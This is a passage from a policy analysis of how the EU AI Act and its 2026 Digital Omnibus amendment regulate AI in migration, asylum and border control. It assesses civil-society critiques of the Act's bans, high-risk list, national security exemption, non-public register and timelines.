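The list applies to these uses only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". An authority that wants to use a polygraph therefore needs a legal basis other than the high-risk label. Recital 60 adds that states must not use AI to circumvent the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement in any way. Recitals guide judges in interpreting a law but create no separate duty, so the campaigners got the sentence they wanted on non-refoulement, but in a fairly weak form.

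Point (d) meets the demand on border surveillance. A tower or drone that detects people and alerts a patrol is high-risk even if it never identifies anyone. The European Commission's guidance page *Migration, asylum and border control management* confirms that point (c) covers the analysis of asylum seekers' phones and voices when officials use the results to judge a claim. Forecasts of total arrivals fall outside all four points. Software that looks for vulnerable people who need help usually does too, because point (b) concerns the risks a person poses, not the risks they face.

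The Commission could later add forecasting to Annex III without a new law. Article 7 lets it add uses within the annex's existing areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how much harm the use has caused and whether the people affected are in a vulnerable position. Parliament or the Council could block the addition.

The Act places duties on both the makers and the users of high-risk systems. A maker must manage risks, check its training data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and state how accurate the system is. A public authority must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Some of these duties address problems the campaigners had raised. For example, makers of systems that keep learning while in use must guard against the kind of feedback loop that Foxglove had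 criticized in the British visa tool.

The duties would not necessarily keep a poor system off the market, because Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum. A company selling a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's would have to declare the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The company would also have to show that this accuracy was appropriate for use at a border. In most cases, the makers of migration systems do this assessment themselves, without an outside body.

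Article 6(3) allows a maker to conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task or an improvement to finished human work. Software that sorts visa files by document type could qualify. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception does not cover the personal risk scores that the campaigners most wanted to ban.

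### Registration, human checks and national security

Makers of high-risk systems, and the public authorities that use them, must normally register the systems in a public EU database. Article 49(4) puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in "a secure non-public section". Only the Commission and the national supervisory authorities can read that section, so a journalist or an asylum lawyer cannot use the database to find out that a system exists. Makers also need not describe the data their systems use or the systems' logic in these entries, and authorities need not file the summary of their fundamental rights assessment. Supervisors can ask for the full documents.

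Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can set this rule aside in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, but the Act's general requirements on human oversight still apply. Suppose cameras compare 20,000 arriving passengers a day with a watch list and wrongly match one in 1,000. Officers would then have 20 false matches a day to check. A large airport could easily have a second person check each one, but a remote crossing with one guard on night duty would find this harder.

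Article 2(3) contains the widest exclusion. The Act does not affect member states' "competences" on national security, and it does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold, deployed or used, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it can cover a border police force as well as an intelligence service.

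The Act's national security exemption covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. If a surveillance tower alerts border patrols to migrants and also supplies images to an intelligence service, the Act still applies to its use for border control. EU law already regulates border checks and asylum, so a government would struggle to claim that an entire border surveillance network serves only national security. It might succeed in claiming this for a single watch list or a short operation, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

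Two other limits on the Act's scope affect migrants. Article 2 covers affected people only if they are "located in the Union", and Statewatch concludes that visa applicants abroad have no right under the Act to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision, though data protection law may give them one. A consulate's AI system must still meet the high-risk requirements. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A new trial like iBorderCtrl's would need a testing plan, a regulator's approval and, outside law enforcement, the travellers' informed consent.

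### When the rules apply

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that no authority had announced any enforcement action in the first year.

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. This argument is reasonable for the makers' technical duties, since a company cannot easily prove compliance with a standard that does not exist yet. It is less convincing for a border agency's duty to assess how its own system affects people's rights.

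EDRi opposed the amendment, and when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, EDRi called the wider package a major rollback of the EU's digital protections. The delay particularly affects migration because of the transitional rules in Article 111. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but a system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus kept that final date and moved the cut-off for existing systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

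If a border force installs its first surveillance tower of a certain model in November 2027, the tower does not have to comply until August 2030. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the start. The later deadline also covers identical towers bought in 2028 or 2029, because the Omnibus recitals extend the exemption to later units of an unchanged model.

The Omnibus did not postpone the registration rules in Article 49, which have formally applied since August 2026. But these rules depend on the classification of systems as high-risk, which starts only in December 2027. Border agencies probably do not have to register anything before then.

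Article 111(1) sets a separate deadline for the large-scale EU databases listed in Annex X, among them the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers' border crossings. AI components of these databases that are in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The Omnibus left this deadline unchanged. It is later than Parliament's but stricter than the Commission's open-ended exemption. The Article 5 bans already apply to the databases, but none prohibits scoring a traveller's risk of irregular migration.

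The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. This was the first time lawmakers had reopened the list of prohibited practices, and they added nothing on migration.

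## How well do the criticisms of the final law hold up?

Molnar criticised the Act in December 2023, soon after negotiators reached their deal and before they released the text. She wrote in Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, that it "falls short on protecting the most vulnerable". She objected that the ban on emotion recognition covered workplaces and schools but not borders, that governments could use the national security carve-out for border technology, and that nothing stopped Frontex from using the predictive tools it had shown interest in a month earlier. She could not yet tell which border systems would count as high-risk.

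Molnar had wanted much more than the final law provides. In a report with the University of Essex and the UN human rights office, she and the law professor Lorna McGregor had recently called for a moratorium on the riskiest border technologies, including surveillance that pushes people onto dangerous terrain.

Molnar's wider claims are weaker. She suggested that the EU's weak protections had emboldened the US government to do little about border technology, but her example, President Biden's executive order on AI, came out before the EU deal. She also wrote that border technology does not deter people from crossing, citing research by Geoffrey Boyce and Samuel Chambers that found a threefold rise in deaths at the US-Mexico border as surveillance expanded. Longer and more dangerous routes may explain the rise, as she argued, but so might an increase in the number of people crossing. The figure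 also does not measure how many people decided not to cross.

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition had the final text when it issued its statement on 13 March 2024, the day of Parliament's vote. It broadly argued that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and security authorities and exempts them from the most important safeguards. Border agencies do get special treatment on publicity and on double-checking biometric matches. But the main duties on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight apply to high-risk border systems as they do to other high-risk systems.

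### Missing bans

The coalition's claim that the Act's prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context" is wrong if taken literally. In *EU’s AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Evelien Brouwer identifies four general bans that could affect border agencies: those on predicting crime, scraping facial images, inferring sensitive traits from biometric data, and real-time facial recognition for law enforcement.

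EU rules let officials refuse a visa or entry to someone they consider a threat to public policy or internal security. Brouwer argues that the AI Act's ban on predicting crime prevents them from basing such a refusal on an AI risk assessment unless the person is already suspected of a crime.

That probably reads the ban too broadly, since the ban covers only assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. Consulate software that also considered a criminal conviction would probably fall outside it. Officials can also consider someone a security threat without predicting a particular crime.

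The European Commission's examples for migration also cover the general ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). This prohibits rating people on their behaviour or personal traits over time and treating them badly as a result, in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did. One of the Commission's examples is a system that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies, and puts some groups through more intensive checks. It closely resembles the tool that the British Home Office suspended in 2020. The Commission classes the system as high-risk and would consider it banned only if it amounted to generalised scoring over time and across contexts.

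The Commission also considers it legal under the AI Act to use software that infers from a traveller's recent online searches whether they are likely to migrate irregularly. The exceptions are uses that amount to social scoring or a prohibited form of crime prediction. So the coalition was right about the practice it most wanted to ban, since a border agency can score individual migrants without breaching Article 5.

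The coalition was also right about AI polygraphs. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that gives border guards a credibility indicator during an airport interview, and one that analyses a visa applicant's voice for signs of lying. Brouwer notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor and the board of EU data protection authorities had both called for a complete ban on lie detectors. But when the coalition says that the Act "enables" dangerous systems, it overlooks that these systems also need a legal basis in another law.

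Other EU law is sometimes stricter than the AI Act. Brouwer points to *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about screening airline passengers' data, in which the EU Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems for setting risk profiles. The court also held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to challenge them. A traveller could also cite the judgment against a similar system for visas or travel authorisations.

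### Gaps in the high-risk list

The coalition says the list of high-risk uses leaves out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners, or forecasting tools". The first item is contradicted by the Commission's examples, which include live facial recognition that compares camera images at a border crossing with stored faces. The examples do not mention fingerprint scanners. A scanner that uses AI to identify an unknown person for migration control would seem to fall under point 7(d) of Annex III, while a device that only checks whether a passport is genuine would not.

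These examples accompany guidelines that are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would not bind the courts, though national supervisors would probably use it as a starting point.

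In the draft, similar data can fall inside or outside the rules depending on what an authority does with the result:

| System | Outside point 7 | High-risk under point 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstay rates by route and season | Statistics about groups | Flags on named travellers |
| Licence plates and journey times | Selects a vehicle for technical inspection | Alerts guards to a named traveller |
| Health risk of an arriving group | Everyone on the flight gets the same test | Picks out individual passengers |
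| Detection of people at sea | Alerts go only to rescue coordinators | Alerts prompt an interception |
| Cameras in a reception centre | Detect a crowd surge or loud noise | Track people and alert staff |

Suppose an AI system finds that 8% of visitors who arrive by one route in July overstay, compared with 2% of all visitors. An agency can use that statistic to plan staffing without bringing the system under point 7. If software applies the rate to a named traveller on the route and flags her for extra checks, the system is high-risk. The Commission classes the combination as high-risk even if AI only calculates the rates and a separate program does the flagging with a simple rule and no AI.

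The second step is the one that matters to the traveller. If the software flagged all 1,000 July visitors on that route, it would flag 920 people who were going to leave on time.

The health example suggests a way around the rule. The Commission puts the system outside the high-risk list because everyone on the flight gets the same test. By the same reasoning, a system that forecasts overstaying by route might escape the high-risk duties even if guards used its forecast to question every passenger on a flight. The licence plate example has a similar weakness. The Commission does not count software that selects a vehicle for inspection as assessing a person, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. A maker could describe its product as a vehicle scanner even if border guards mainly wanted to question the people inside.

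The Commission reads the high-risk list broadly when it comes to surveillance. Besides towers and drones, it includes satellite services that prompt a patrol and maritime surveillance that leads to an interception, even on the high seas. Search and rescue systems fall outside the list only if they do nothing else, so a coastguard's surveillance drones would still be covered even if they were sometimes used for rescues. Centaur, the Greek system for refugee camps, would probably be high-risk if it tracks individuals, but perhaps not if it only detects disturbances.

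The real gap in the Act is forecasting. The Commission confirms that a system may be used to find trends, anticipate migration flows and identify possible smuggling networks without being classed as high-risk, as long as nobody can identify individuals from the data. Border agencies can therefore use forecasts to decide where to send patrols without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. A patrol that then carries out a pushback breaks other laws, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the forecast or assess how its use might affect people's rights.

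Brouwer also points to software that matches refugees with places to resettle, which Annex III does not mention. She says the list omits phone data extraction and dialect recognition too, although she writes elsewhere in the same article that it covers language recognition in asylum cases. The Commission's examples include both phone data extraction and dialect recognition, though a program that only extracts location data from a phone, without assessing it, could qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks.

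The coalition's complaint about the large EU databases is accurate for the high-risk duties, since existing AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply. How much this matters depends on how much AI the databases contain. Brouwer wrote in December 2024 that the planned ETIAS screening did not so far involve AI, though eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, had suggested in a report using machine learning to find "suspicious requests". If ETIAS uses only fixed rules written by people, the AI Act will not regulate its profiling even after 2030.

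### Who can see the register

The coalition said that the non-public register would make it "impossible" for affected people, civil society and journalists to know where authorities use AI. Supervisors can still read the entries on migration. Under Article 74, each member state must assign supervision of migration systems to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. These supervisors can demand a maker's documentation and training data, and can see the source code if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

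A supervisor can learn far more about a system than a public register would reveal, but it must not disclose confidential information. Supervision will also vary in quality between countries. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the first 14 national arrangements available, found that some countries had left out their data protection authorities altogether.

Article 74 makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for supervising Frontex, but Article 49 opens the non-public section of the register only to the Commission and the national authorities. Read literally, Article 49 gives the Supervisor no right to consult the entries on Frontex's systems, though it could still ask Frontex for the information.

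Outsiders can still use tenders, research grants and requests for documents, from which the campaigners had already described dozens of systems, but these sources are slow and often incomplete. Brouwer writes that when Patrick Breyer sued for the iBorderCtrl documents, the EU Court of Justice accepted that the companies' commercial interests justified limiting disclosure. A person in the EU who receives a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the AI's role, but that is of little use to someone who has no reason to suspect that AI was involved. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, but the exemption makes it much harder to find out about a system before it harms anyone.

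### National security and exports

The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) makes the national security exclusion much narrower than the coalition claimed. The coalition called it "in essence a blanket exemption" that authorities could in theory use in any migration or policing matter.

EU case law further narrows the AI Act's national security exception. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the EU Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court tied national security to activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. It treated the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime as a matter of public security instead.

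A government would find it hard to present everyday irregular migration as a national security threat under that test. It would have a better argument if a hostile state were organising crossings to destabilise the country.

Vogiatzoglou still takes the campaigners' fear seriously. Member states have no common definition of national security, and she warns that some may be eager to stretch the exclusion to border management. She cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for governments invoking national security to avoid oversight. The Act also excludes private companies working for security services, which arguably conflicts with the court's earlier rulings. But until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities will have to enforce the limits of the exclusion. Molnar's more cautious wording, that the exemption "can encapsulate" border technologies, describes the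 risk better than "blanket exemption".

The coalition was right about exports. The Act applies to makers that sell AI systems or put them into service in the EU, to users based there, and to foreign makers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. A European company could therefore develop a system that infers a person's religion from their face and sell it to a border force outside the EU, for use only in that country, without breaching Article 5. The company might still need a licence under the EU's separate rules on exports of sensitive technology. The Act would cover the company if the foreign border force sent the results to an EU agency for use in Europe.

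### Whether better risk ratings would be enough

Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, questions analyses that assess separately whether the law gave each border system the right risk level. She argues that this approach misses what the systems have in common: they depend on taking data from people who can hardly refuse, they direct patrols towards people before they arrive, and developers improve them by experimenting on migrants.

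Her reading of the Act is sometimes too bleak. She writes that excluding border zones from "publicly accessible spaces" permits unregulated AI, but biometric identification there is still high-risk and subject to data protection law. She also says that the Act plays down the risks of both forecasting and individual risk assessment, but this is true only of forecasting. Her proposed remedies, a higher risk rating for predictive systems and an end to the transparency exemptions, are the kind of changes that a system-by-system analysis would recommend.

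Her argument is more convincing for surveillance than for decisions about individuals. If software wrongly marks an asylum seeker's passport as forged, better testing and a careful official can prevent the harm. But if a tower correctly detects a family and guards force them back across the border, the family loses the chance to claim asylum even though the system met its accuracy requirement. Rules on AI quality cannot prevent that, and a ban on the tower would not stop guards from spotting families with binoculars and forcing them back.

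The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has considered combining safeguards with bans. *Artificial intelligence and migration* (Honkonen, 2025) presents a draft resolution from the migration committee of its Parliamentary Assembly. The committee accepts that AI can make migration systems more efficient and may reduce human error. It calls for impact assessments before authorities deploy a system, independent evaluations and mandatory human review. It also encourages forecasts of climate migration so that governments can plan humanitarian help.

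But the draft also calls for bans on automated credibility assessments, emotion recognition and risk profiling based on nationality or ethnicity, which brings it close to the coalition's original demands. It says all three lack scientific validity. That is a good objection to emotion recognition but a weaker one to profiling by nationality, which may help predict overstaying but still be unfair to the individual. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so adopting the text would put only political pressure on the EU.

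### The coalition's work since 2024

Since the vote, the coalition has turned much of its attention to the laws that give border agencies their powers. In June 2026 Parliament approved the Return Regulation, which governs the deportation of people without a right to stay. The coalition criticised it that September in EDRi's *What you need to know about the EU’s new digital deportation regime*. It says the law lets authorities search homes and other premises, seize phones, and take biometric data by force as a last resort. Officials often have to identify people before another country will accept them, and these powers are meant to help with that. The coalition considers the powers disproportionate and objects that police could carry out raids without independent judicial control.

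Most of these powers do not depend on AI, so a stronger AI Act would not have stopped them. The high-risk list also may not fully cover the AI that authorities do use. Point 7(c) covers phone analysis only as part of an application, so it does not cover phone analysis for a deportation, though a tool that identifies a person might still fall under point 7(d).

The Commission proposed a new regulation for Frontex on 27 October 2026. In EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre*, the coalition says the agency's budget would almost double, to nearly €12 billion for 2028–2034. Frontex would analyse national data to predict how many deportations it needs to support. A new centre would monitor social media for suspicious trends in people's movements and feed aggregated data into the agency's risk analysis. If these tools dealt only with totals and trends, they would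 fall into the gap the AI Act leaves for forecasting. The coalition compares the future agency to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal.

*Digital Borders Exposed*, the online tool that the coalition launched in November 2026, partly replaces the public register that it failed to win. Users can search by place, type of technology, legal basis or political purpose. Protect Not Surveil credits the content to six people, not including Molnar, from Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, the Catalan organisation Lafede and the University of Warwick. The university also funded the project.

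The tool is openly partisan. It includes laws, public money, private investment and "narratives" in the surveillance infrastructure, and its purpose is to tell users how the technologies "will harm us". A journalist could use it to find systems worth investigating, but would have to look elsewhere for the agencies' reasons for using them and for evidence of how well they work.
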